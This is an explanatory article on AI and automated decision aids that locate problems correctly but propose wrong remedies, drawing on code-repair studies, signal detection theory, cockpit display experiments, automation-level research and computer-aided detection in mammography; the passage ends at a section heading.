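# AI findings that locate a problem correctly but propose the wrong remedy

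## What it means to be right about the place and wrong about the remedy

AI code reviewers check programs for bugs, scanners outline possible tumours on X-rays, and hospital systems warn that a patient may be getting worse. The output of such tools can include a place to look, an explanation of what is wrong there, and a proposed remedy. Each part can be right or wrong independently of the others. For example, an AI reviewer can find the one faulty line in a large program and then propose a change that leaves the fault in or replaces it with a new one. Anyone acting on the output therefore needs to know how far to trust each part.

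Suppose a restaurant's booking program crashed overnight. An AI reviewer reports that the crash is at line 212 of the billing file, where the program divides the price of a dinner by the number of guests. The reviewer says the guest list was empty because the booking form accepts bookings with no names, and proposes fixing the crash by counting an empty list as one guest.

The line number is right. The explanation is right that the program divided by zero but wrong to blame the form, which works properly. The list was empty because every guest had cancelled. The patch stops the crash, but it is wrong because the program then bills the organiser for the whole dinner, even though nobody came. The correct repair goes on the same line and closes the bill at zero when the list is empty.

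A test that checked only for the crash would pass the bad patch. A programmer who rejected the whole report because of the patch would lose the line number, which may be the most time-consuming part to find. According to research cited in *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026), locating the fault takes more than half of all debugging time.

### Location, diagnosis and remedy

A *finding* is one item of an AI's output. It has a *location*, usually a *diagnosis* (what is wrong there) and often a *remedy* (the proposed action). The *pointer* is the location used alone. The *overseer* is the person who decides what to do with the finding and answers for the result.

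*BLAgent* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a real counterpart to the restaurant's bug, from the algebra library SymPy. An AI repair program changed the same line as the developers did, but its patch, though valid code, did not fix the bug. The patch added a condition so that one branch of the equation solver ran only when there was a single unknown. The developers' fix instead makes the solver stop with an error when a system has too few equations to determine its solutions.

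*Functional Cache Grafting* (2026) gives a rough idea of how loosely finding a fault can be connected to fixing it. It describes a system that writes control code for robots and patches the code when an action fails. The system chose the right stretch of code and fixed the failure in 43% of patching attempts, and chose the right stretch but did not fix the failure in 27%. In 16% it chose the wrong stretch but the failure went away anyway, and in the remaining 14% it chose the wrong stretch and the failure persisted. The system therefore fixed 61% of the failures it had located correctly and 53% of those it had not, a smaller gap than one might expect.

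Results from other experiments differ on how much a good location helps. In *Loc2Repair* (2026), naming the right file helped all three repair models tested but left many bugs unrepaired. Shi, Yang and Chen passed the output of six bug-locating tools to newer AI repair agents, in 18 combinations of tool and model. The success rate fell in 17 combinations, by up to 4.45 percentage points, and rose by 0.40 points in the other. Adding a description of the bug's cause could improve repair beyond what the location alone achieved.

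The most likely reason for the disagreement is that a location is of little help to someone who would have found it anyway. *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Its tool produces a span of lines, a root cause and a solution idea for each bug, and the smaller repair models, which were poor at finding the right file, gained most from it. A language model also graded each part of a finding against the developers' real fix. In the one pairing of repair model and software framework for which *SHERLOC* compares these grades with outcomes, successful repair correlated most strongly with the grade for the solution (0.46), followed by the root cause (0.41) and the location (0.36), though the differences are small. The harm from poor findings is clearer. Where the average grade fell below 4 out of 5, the repair model fixed 31.3% of bugs with the finding and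 38.5% without it.

### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

Signal detection theory offers a clean way to score locations. Radar engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s to describe how well an observer tells a faint signal from noise. Here it gives four possible outcomes: the tool can mark a place that has a real problem (a hit), pass over such a place (a miss), mark a sound place (a false alarm), or leave a sound place alone (a correct rejection).

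Suppose a program has 1,000 files, 20 of them defective, and a tool marks 80% of the defective files and 5% of the sound ones.

| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective files | 16 hits | 4 misses | 20 |
| Sound files | 49 false alarms | 931 correct rejections | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The *hit rate* is the share of real problems that the tool marks (0.80 here), and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound places that it marks (0.05 here). Neither rate means much alone, since a tool that marked every file would have a perfect hit rate.

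To combine them, the theory assumes that the tool computes a degree of suspicion for each file. The scores of the sound files form one bell curve, and the scores of the defective files form another of the same width, further to the right. The tool marks every file whose score lies beyond a cut-off. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ (say "d-prime"), also known as the sensitivity index:

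d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64. In the example, d′ is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. A d′ of 0 would mean the tool did no better than chance.

The cut-off is the *criterion*, the amount of evidence that the tool requires before it raises an alarm. It is usually measured as C = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which comes to 0.40 here. The positive sign means that the tool is biased against raising an alarm. If its makers lowered C to 0 and d′ stayed the same, the hit rate would rise to 0.89 and the false-alarm rate to 0.11. The tool would find about 18 defects instead of 16, but it would also raise some 56 more false alarms and be no better at telling bad files from good ones. The mammogram study *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*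 uses both formulas and warns that "sensitivity" means d′ to psychologists but the hit rate to doctors.

The overseer gets a list of marks, and the share of them that fall on a real problem is the *precision*, or in medicine the positive predictive value. Here it is 16 out of 65, about 25%. The tool sounds good, but about three in four of its alarms are false because the *base rate*, the share of inspected places that contain a real problem, is only 2%. If 200 of the 1,000 files were defective, the same tool with the same d′ would have a precision of 80%. In breast screening, about 5 patients in 1,000 have cancer, according to the textbook chapter *The FROC paradigm and visual search*, so the same tool's precision there would be about 7%.

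Suppose that every mark comes with a patch, and that half of the patches on true marks are right. Then only 8 of the 65 findings, about 12%, are wholly correct. An overseer who judged the tool by its patches would probably switch it off. Yet reading the 65 marked files covers 16 of the 20 defects, about one for every four files, compared with one in fifty when reading files at random. This comparison holds only if a programmer who opens a defective file recognises the defect, which is doubtful if the file runs to thousands of lines and the tool's diagnosis leads away from the fault.

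### Scoring the place as well as the alarm

A researcher can move the criterion from strict to lax and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each setting. The resulting *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve is the standard picture of a detector's performance. The area under it is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect detection.

Ordinary ROC analysis ignores location. A radiologist gives each image a single rating for confidence that there is disease somewhere in it. If the radiologist misses a tumour on the left of a mammogram and mistakes healthy tissue on the right for cancer, the analysis records a true positive, because the image contains cancer and the radiologist called it abnormal. *A Brief History of Free-Response Receiver Operating Characteristic Paradigm Data Analysis* says that the two mistakes "cancel", but both would matter to a surgeon who relied on the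 report. *The FROC paradigm and visual search* explains that an expert who finds the tumour and a novice who picks healthy tissue get the same credit, so a study needs more readers and more images to tell them apart.

The 1,000-file example avoids the problem by scoring every file separately. Radiology has an equivalent, region-of-interest analysis, in which the researcher divides the image into regions and the reader rates each one. Other methods let the reader choose the place.

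In *localization ROC* (LROC), the reader rates the whole image and then marks the most suspicious spot, even on an image that looks healthy. The mark counts as correct only if it lands within a stated distance of the lesion. *Examining the Influence of Digital Phantom Models in Virtual Imaging Trials*, an experiment with simulated breast images, set that distance at 2 mm from the centre of a 3 mm lesion.

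*Free-response ROC* (FROC) removes the limit of one mark. The name goes back to experiments reported by the psychologist J. P. Egan in 1961, in which listeners pressed a button whenever they heard a brief tone in noise, without knowing how many tones would come. A radiologist in an FROC study marks as many spots as seem worth reporting, or none, and rates each mark. The vertical axis of the plot shows the share of all lesions that have a mark close enough to count. The horizontal axis shows the number of other marks per image, which can exceed 1 because an image has no fixed number of healthy places to divide by. If the 1,000 files made up ten programs of 100 files each, the tool's point would be at 0.80 on the vertical axis and 4.9 false marks per program on the horizontal axis.

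The notation in *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices* (2025) shows explicitly that an unmarked lesion has no rating. An analyst therefore cannot recover the lesion by lowering the threshold afterwards.

### How close is close enough

Both methods depend on the tolerance, and a generous one inflates the reader's score. *Spatial localization accuracy of radiologists in free response studies* explains that on X-rays, a larger radius turns false marks into correct ones with no change in what anyone saw. For a round lesion 10 mm across, *The FROC paradigm and visual search* suggests picturing two touching coins of that size, which allows a mark up to 10 mm from the lesion's centre. The chapter treats this as a rule of thumb and leaves the decision to clinical judgement about what the next doctor needs.

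The acceptance radius, which is how far a mark can be from a nodule's centre and still count as correct, may not matter very much with radiologists, because people who see a nodule tend to put the mark on it. In *On the choice of acceptance radius in free-response observer performance studies*, Haygood, Ryan and colleagues (2013) had 21 radiologists read 80 chest X-rays, half of which showed nodules. At least 70% of the marks fell within 10 pixels of the centre for small nodules, 20 for medium and 30 for large. The researchers inspected 72 marks that were less than 50 pixels from a centre, and only one was outside the nodule's border.

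In code, a location can be judged by file, function or line, and scores fall as the unit gets smaller. Al Mamun and Uddin's tool ranked the right file first for 86.7% of 300 real bugs, and the right function first for 72.6%. On the same bugs, Tamoyan and colleagues' tool ranked a right file first 84.33% of the time, but the line spans it identified covered only 39.14% of what the developers had changed.

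How common the pattern of right place and wrong remedy appears to be also depends on how close a location must be to count as right. Al Mamun and Uddin traced 177 bugs for which a repair program had produced a patch that failed. In 158 of them, the right file was among the three the program had to work with, so nearly nine in ten failures fit the pattern when location is judged by file. Most of those 158 went wrong at the function or the line. Only 18.1% of the 177, about 32 bugs, had the correct file, function and line, even with the patch allowed to start about five lines away from the developers' fix.

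The pattern almost disappears under a stricter rule, which counts a patch as right about the place only if it changes the same lines as the developers' patch. *LLVM-Bench* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI repair on LLVM, a compiler system of about 53 million lines. About 64% of the wrong patches could not be applied to the code, and another 18% stopped the compiler from building. Only 0.53% met the stricter rule and still failed the tests. This result weighs against the smaller studies, but the developers' patches averaged 130 lines across three files, so few patches of any quality would change exactly the same lines.

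Strict matching can also mark good work as wrong. The system described in *MemRepair* (2026) repaired some security holes by changing files that the human experts never touched. Where the experts had corrected a low-level function, the system often blocked the bad input in the code that called it. This stops the attack under test, but other callers of the function may remain exposed. Shi and colleagues likewise found that a repair can succeed in places that the developers' patch did not change.

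For an overseer, a reported location is close enough if the fault lies within the area they can search with little effort. In one of Al Mamun and Uddin's cases, a repair program working on Django, a framework for building websites, had the right file but aimed at line 309, when the fault was near line 229. Its patch was useless, but the same program wrote a correct one after the researchers supplied the correct line. A person reading the file might have found the fault by scrolling up, or might have spent hours searching around line 309.

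Tamoyan and colleagues measured the effect on a larger scale, using 371 bugs for which their tool identified exactly the right files. AI repair succeeded 82.5% of the time when the tool's line spans also covered every edit the developers made, compared with 59.9% when coverage was incomplete. Differences in bug difficulty probably explain some of the gap, since a one-line fix is easier both to cover and to write.

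### Automation bias

None of these scores includes the overseer, who can make mistakes that the tool's accuracy does not predict. The usual term is *automation bias*, which has two forms. A person may follow a wrong suggestion, as when the restaurant's programmer applies the one-guest patch, or miss a problem because the tool did not mark it, as when a reviewer skims an unmarked file and overlooks one of the four defects the tool missed.

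In the 1,000-file example, 57 of the 65 patches are wrong, 49 of them on sound code and 8 on real defects. The *wrong-remedy acceptance rate* is the share of wrong remedies that overseers accept after seeing them. If this rate were 25% and overseers also accepted every correct patch, about 14 bad changes would enter the program along with 8 good ones. The 8 wrong patches on real defects may be the hardest to reject. A programmer who checks line 212 and sees that it does crash has confirmed the tool's finding, and may therefore trust its patch. Experiments are needed to show whether people do this.

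Misses are harder to judge. The 935 unmarked files contain 4 defects, a rate of 0.4% compared with 2% for the whole program, so it is partly sensible to read them less closely. This becomes automation bias when a person misses a defect they would have caught without the tool, and a study needs a comparison with people working unaided to show that.

An overseer who saw only the pointers could not accept a wrong patch, but would also lose the 8 good ones. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong patch does and how much a good one helps, as well as on how many there are of each. Aviation researchers faced an early version of this choice, and their four-stage model of automation separates aids that inform from aids that recommend or act.

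Four questions apply to any tool that locates problems and proposes remedies, whether it monitors an aircraft or a code base. How accurately does it locate the problem, given the precision the person searching needs? How good is the remedy when the location is right? How much effort does it take to check the findings, including false alarms? What did people do with the findings? The repair experiments on code don't answer the last question, because they all passed the findings to another program.

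## Cockpit and control-room aids: reporting a state or commanding an action

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can both cause a loss of control, but they require nearly opposite responses. To recover from a wing stall, a pilot lowers the nose and adds power, whereas recovering from a tailplane stall generally requires pulling the nose up and retracting the flaps. An aid that misidentifies where the ice is can therefore lead a pilot to make things worse.

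In 2001 Sarter and Schroeder used this problem to compare two kinds of display. A *status display* reports a condition, here whether there was ice and where. A *command display* gives an instruction, here how to set the aircraft's controls. The researchers divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine, with no aid, the status display or the command display. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Across these approaches, the researchers varied whether the aid was right, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice began to form and whether the autopilot was on.

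Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the aid was right, but pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid when the aid was wrong. The loss was especially large with the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless designers can count on a perfectly reliable aid.

The effect of familiarity poses a problem for designers of such aids. Pilots who know the right response to a condition can compare it with the command on the screen, but those who have never met the condition have little to compare the command with, and they are the ones who most want to be told what to do.

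In the experiment, a wrong report of where the ice was did less harm than a wrong command. The likely reason is that a pilot who reads "tail ice" still has to work out what to do, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft is not behaving as it should. With only nine pilots in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain. The experiment also does not isolate the case of a correct location and a wrong remedy, because a system that mistakes tail ice for wing ice gives the wrong command as a result of getting the location wrong.

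### Identifying aircraft and choosing targets

Crocoll and Coury had found a similar difference in 1990, in a laboratory task where students identified aircraft with an imperfect aid that gave either status information or a recommendation. Wrong recommendations harmed their performance more than wrong status information did. The students had no other task, so the difference does not depend on people being too busy to check.

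Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) also varied how often the aid was right, from 80% of the time in one condition to 60% in the other. Eighteen people played a military command-and-control simulation in which they chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. They worked with one form of aid that only organised information and three that supported the decision itself.

Reliable aids of every kind made decisions faster. In the 80% condition, the aid's errors reduced accuracy more when it supported the decision than when it only organised information. In the 60% condition, errors reduced accuracy with both kinds of aid. One explanation is that people keep checking an aid that often fails but stop checking one that rarely does, and a recommendation is the easiest output to use without checking. If so, improving a tool's remedies could make each remaining bad one more dangerous.

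### Four stages of automation

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a model that puts these aids on a common scale. It divides the work a machine can take over into four stages, which follow the steps a person takes to handle a problem.

1. *Information acquisition*: the machine gathers or filters data, as when sensors pick up signs of ice.
2. *Information analysis*: it combines the data into an assessment, such as "ice on the tail".
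3. *Action selection*: it chooses or recommends a response, such as retracting the flaps.
4. *Action implementation*: it carries out the response, as an autopilot does.

A pointer to a problem belongs to the first two stages, as does a diagnosis, which the second stage produces. A remedy belongs to the third stage, and an AI tool that applies its own patch carries out the fourth. The line between the second and third stages separates the status display from the command display, and a hospital alert that flags a patient from one that recommends a treatment.

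Each stage also has levels of automation. At the third stage, a low-level aid offers several options, a higher-level aid picks one and acts unless the person vetoes it, and an aid at the highest level decides alone. The stages are largely independent, so a system can diagnose a problem fully automatically and still leave the choice of action entirely to a person.

Researchers call the combination of stage and level the *degree of automation*. A later stage or a higher level counts as more automation, but the scale can't be used to rank two tools when one has the later stage and the other has the higher level. For example, one tool might issue a single firm diagnosis and no remedy, while another offers a tentative diagnosis and five possible patches.

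### A meta-analysis of 18 experiments

If automation helps more as its degree rises, it might also hurt more when it fails. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey looked for the effect in 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

Few of the original publications gave effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by performance. They treated two conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings, for each experiment and averaged the values across experiments. Tau is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if there is no relation.

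| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.242 | .056 |

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what the system is doing and what it is likely to do next. In the table, people with more automation did better while it worked, but tended to lose situation awareness and to do worse once it stopped. The table doesn't show how large these differences were, because an experiment with only two conditions scores 1 if the difference between them is significant, whatever its size.

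Onnasch and colleagues then looked separately at the six experiments that compared information-analysis aids with action-selection aids, including the icing experiment and those by Crocoll and Coury and by Rovira. The average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown, so the trade-off looked much steeper between these two kinds of aid than elsewhere. The researchers suggest that people stay aware of the situation when they choose the action themselves, much as they remember words better when they have produced them than when they have only read them.

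The figure of −.90 has less support than it appears to, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Their values were −.816 and −1, and the same three researchers, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, ran both.

The meta-analysis also concerns a different kind of failure, in which the aid stops working altogether and the person has to do the task by hand. The person then knows that the aid has gone and has difficulty taking over, whereas a bad patch or a false command is hard to notice because the aid seems to work normally. Wrong advice entered the meta-analysis mainly through situation awareness, because the researchers counted following a wrong suggestion as one sign of lost awareness, along with questionnaires and other measures. The three experiments with faulty aids are therefore better evidence about wrong remedies than the average across all 18, even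 though each is small.

### Do the results hold for experts at work?

Most of the 18 experiments took place in laboratories with students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four used participants other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four, made no difference in two and worsened it in one. The only one that measured performance after a breakdown found no effect, and neither did the three that measured situation awareness.

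The two critics also doubt that designers can use such scales. They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that wrote fixed levels of automation into their policies and later dropped the levels. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off separately, and the combinations do not fall into a single order from least to most automated.

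In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear operators. The crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room. The study compared manual work with three degrees of automation in a computerised system that helped crews carry out the procedures. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. Neither workload nor performance in handling failures showed the expected effect.

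Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulated emergency did not test the lumberjack effect, because a valve in the plant failed to close while the system guiding the operators kept working. More help from a working aid might well improve how operators handle a stuck valve. To test the effect, the experiment would have needed the aid to disappear or suggest a wrong step.

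They had four other complaints:

- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off.
- Its measure of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important, and someone can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.
- Each condition had eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference.
- The operators themselves reported more trouble staying "in the loop" as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.

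In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is an open question how far the effect applies in real work.

The first complaint seems decisive for wrong remedies, because an experiment in which the aid is never wrong cannot show what people do with bad advice. This experiment is better read as evidence that trained crews can use good advice without losing their understanding of the plant. The general criticism about students is fair, but it does not apply to the icing experiment, which was one of the four exceptions. It used commercial pilots in a full-scope simulator and was the only one of the four in which automation improved routine performance. Its finding about wrong commands does not appear in the critics' comparison because the meta-analysis had no column for wrong advice.

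### How reliable an aid must be

None of these comparisons shows when an imperfect aid is better than nothing. Wickens and Dixon estimated this in 2007 for diagnostic aids, such as alarms, that report a problem without recommending an action. They fitted a line to 35 data points from 20 studies, relating the aid's reliability to its effect on performance. The line crossed zero at about 70% reliability, below which people did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability mattered more under a heavy workload, presumably because people depended on the aid to free their attention for other tasks.

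A short calculation shows what such a threshold implies. Let r be the share of cases in which the aid is right, G the gain over unaided work when it is right, and L the loss when it is wrong. The aid helps on average if rG is greater than (1 − r)L, which is the same as

r > L / (G + L).

A threshold of 70% means that L is about 2.3 times G, so one wrong output cancels the benefit of a little more than two right ones. If L were four times G, the threshold would be 80%. The icing experiment suggests that commands have a larger L than status reports, so they need higher reliability to be worth having, unless they also bring a larger gain. The calculation treats G and L as fixed, but Rovira's results suggest that L can grow as errors become rarer.

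The 70% figure is also easy to misapply, because reliability in this sense counts every correct output, including cases where the tool correctly marks nothing. The imaginary tool that checked 1,000 files was right about 947 of them, which makes it almost 95% reliable, yet only a quarter of its marks fell on a real defect. A tool that marked nothing would have been 98% reliable. Where problems are rare, an overseer learns more from the precision and the hit rate.

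Later research suggests that people do not always use an aid well, even when it passes the threshold. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises studies of diagnostic aids in which people relied more on an aid as its reliability rose, but by less than the improvement warranted. People facing a hard task sometimes make the opposite mistake and rely on an aid that is worse than their own judgement, which Wickens and Dixon compared to holding on to a concrete life preserver.

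Pharmer and colleagues had students steer a simulated ship away from collisions with an aid that recommended turning left or right. The aid gave the wrong direction 4 of the 32 times a turn was needed. In an earlier experiment with a similar aid, students had followed its advice 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. When they followed it, they passed the other ship at more than twice the distance than when they did not. They accepted 89% of the recommendations to turn right, which agreed with the navigation rules they had learned, but only 63% of those to turn left. They seem to have judged each recommendation by whether it matched a rule they knew, and so rejected good advice that broke the rule.

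In the new experiments, telling students beforehand which factors the aid considered, including the navigation rules, made them follow it more often and steer more safely. Showing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation made no difference. Similar information had helped pilots in the follow-up to the icing experiment, McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. One group of 15 instructor pilots saw a continually updated reading of the system's confidence, while another 15 were told only its overall reliability. The pilots with the updates had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. The students could not change course once they had committed to a turn. A confidence reading may be more useful to someone who can still undo the remedy.

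## Computer marks on mammograms

Breast screening has the longest record of people working with software that points out possible problems. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software analyses X-ray images of the breasts and marks each spot that looks suspicious. The mark can show whether the suspected abnormality is a mass or calcifications (specks of calcium that sometimes accompany cancer), but it proposes no remedy. The radiologist should first read the images without the marks, then look at the marked spots and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

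The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998, and its use spread quickly after Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised payments for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

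### Why nearly all the marks are false

About 5 in 1,000 women who come for screening have breast cancer. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports that ImageChecker, the system used in many of the older studies, marked about 90% of cancers and made an average of 2.06 marks per woman. For 1,000 women, it would make about 2,060 marks and find 4 or 5 of the cancers. Even if each of those cancers had two marks, one in each view of the breast, only about 9 marks would be right, a precision of 0.4%.

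Computer-aided detection (CAD) makes roughly 450 false marks for every cancer it marks. The US National Institutes of Health press release *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) gives the number as about 2,000. The higher figure fits better as the number of false marks for every *extra* cancer found. On the most optimistic view that Lehman and colleagues considered, for every 1,000 women, CAD reveals one cancer that the radiologist would have missed and makes 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

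The absence of marks can be more informative to a radiologist than their presence, as Alberdi and colleagues suggested. In the image sets of one British trial, the software left between 23% and 41% of the healthy women's mammograms unmarked. At 30%, about 700 of the 995 healthy women would have at least one mark. A woman with a mark would then have at most a 0.7% chance of cancer, only slightly above the 0.5% for all women, while a woman with no marks would have a chance of less than 0.2%.

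### Two large evaluations

In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first large evaluation of CAD in ordinary practice. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three US states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities began using CAD during that time, so the researchers could compare their results before and after.

Lehman and colleagues studied a later period, 2003 to 2009, when digital images had replaced film and radiologists had more practice with the software. They compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, from 323,973 women at 66 facilities.

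In the table, sensitivity is the radiologists' own hit rate. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they did not recall.

| | Fenton, before CAD | Fenton, after CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In Fenton's study, biopsies rose by 20%, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. The rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, because radiologists used CAD to read the mammograms of only 156 women with cancer. According to the NIH release, the researchers estimated that there were 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies for each additional cancer found.

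The before-and-after rates give a d′ of 2.15 without CAD and 2.13 with it, while the criterion C falls from 0.22 to 0.07, so the radiologists became more willing to recall women but no better at telling who had cancer. A small experiment, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, shows the same pattern. With CAD, 19 radiologists recognised more of the cancers (42.1% instead of 32.2%) but also recalled more of the healthy women (23.9% instead of 16.9%), and d′ stayed at about 0.5. Fenton's full analysis, which adjusted for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities, was less favourable to CAD. The area under the ROC curve was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it.

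Lehman's later study no longer found extra false alarms, but it still found no benefit. The most worrying result came from 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, typically because only some of their sites had it. Their sensitivity was 89.6% without CAD and 83.3% with it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this subgroup, and neither study assigned CAD at random, so differences between sites may explain part of the gap.

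CAD did better in a randomised trial in England. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared one reader using CAD with the usual two readers in 31,057 women. The single reader with CAD found 87.2% of the cancers and the pair found 87.7%, though the single reader recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%). The US studies tested CAD mainly as an addition to one reader, but it may have some value as a substitute for a second reader.

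### Cancers the software missed

Sensitivity did not clearly rise with CAD, which is odd if CAD marks some cancers that radiologists would overlook. One explanation is that the absence of a mark leads radiologists to overlook other cancers that they would have caught without CAD.

Alberdi and colleagues tested this with 60 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. They chose mammograms on which ImageChecker had missed 20 of the 30 cancers. It had made no marks on 9 of those 20 mammograms and had marked only the wrong places on the other 11. Twenty experienced readers saw the mammograms with the software's marks, and 19 others saw them without. The table shows how often each group recalled the women with cancer.

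| What the software did with the cancer | Readers with marks | Readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Made no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |

Some of the cancers were probably impossible to see. When the researchers excluded six that experienced readers judged nearly undetectable, readers with the software still recalled only 33% of the women whose mammograms had no marks, compared with 54% for readers without it.

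The study's design partly explains the size of the effect. The researchers did not assign readers to the groups at random, and those with the software had learned in the earlier British trial that it rarely missed a cancer. No one told them that it would now miss two-thirds of cancers, and several did not notice. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, five said the marks had been more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

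The earlier trial avoids most of these problems. Its 50 readers each saw the same 180 mammograms with and without the marks, and on average CAD changed neither their sensitivity nor their specificity. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, reanalysed the 45 cancer cases that at least one reader had failed to recall. They scored each suspicious feature separately, using the forms on which the readers had drawn what they saw.

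Compared with reading without the software, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to call a cancerous feature suspicious when the software had marked it correctly, and 3.7 points less likely when it had not. The two effects roughly cancelled out, which is why readers' average score stayed the same even though the marks influenced them. False marks made readers 4.9 points more likely to call a harmless feature suspicious.

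The forms also showed that in 13.5% of the decisions to recall a woman with cancer, the reader had picked out the wrong spot. Ordinary ROC analysis does not reveal this error. There were 196 such recalls both with and without CAD, so the marks did not change how often it happened.

An average can also hide opposite effects on different readers. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013), another analysis of the same trial, found that CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 less skilled readers on the 45 easier cancers, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most skilled readers on the 15 hardest cancers. The researchers chose these groups after looking at the data, and six readers is a very small sample, so the second result is little more than a reason to check experts separately.

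A separate US experiment found a similar effect. The magazine Patient Care reported that radiologists working without CAD identified 37.4% of the cancers that CAD did not mark, but only 30.1% when they had CAD. For the cancers that CAD marked, it made almost no difference (82.7% without it and 83.1% with it).

### Why people overlook what has no mark

The simplest explanation is that people stop searching too soon. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tested this explanation in *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (2012) by tracking the eyes of 47 untrained people as they looked for a target hidden in visual noise. For some, a simulated CAD system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the harmless shapes.

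In the first of two experiments, the marks showed where a target might be. They improved performance overall, but people using CAD missed unmarked targets more often than people without it missed similar ones. In the second experiment, the marks helped people judge what an object was rather than find it. These marks did not clearly improve performance or clearly increase missed targets. In both experiments, people with CAD looked at a smaller part of the image. The participants were not radiologists, and the test images, which showed letter-like shapes in noise, were much simpler than mammograms, but the study shows directly that marks can shorten a search.

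*Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes two possibilities besides reduced search. A radiologist may see a faint abnormality, notice that it has no mark, and take this as evidence that it is harmless, although the makers did not design the marks for diagnosis. Or a radiologist who must keep recalls down may start to require stronger evidence before recalling a patient for an unmarked spot, to offset the recalls that the marks prompt.

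It is reasonable to spend less time on an unmarked mammogram, as it was on the unmarked files in the 1,000-file example, so none of this has to be laziness. The harm falls on the few women whose cancers the software has missed.

Whether computer marks help radiologists depends on how accurate the marks are. In Zheng's *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (2001), seven radiologists read mammograms without marks and under four marking schemes. The schemes marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and added either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The radiologists did significantly better with the most accurate scheme than without marks, but their performance fell as the marks became less accurate. Less accurate marks also made them miss more abnormalities in unmarked areas.

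One precaution is to hide the marks until the radiologist has finished, and a small study described in AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* supports this. But readers in the British trial were told to look at the films first, and the marks still affected them. Alberdi and colleagues add that a stricter procedure could backfire if it puts readers under more time pressure, and would do little if the main problem is that readers require stronger evidence for unmarked spots.

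### When the AI names the wrong category

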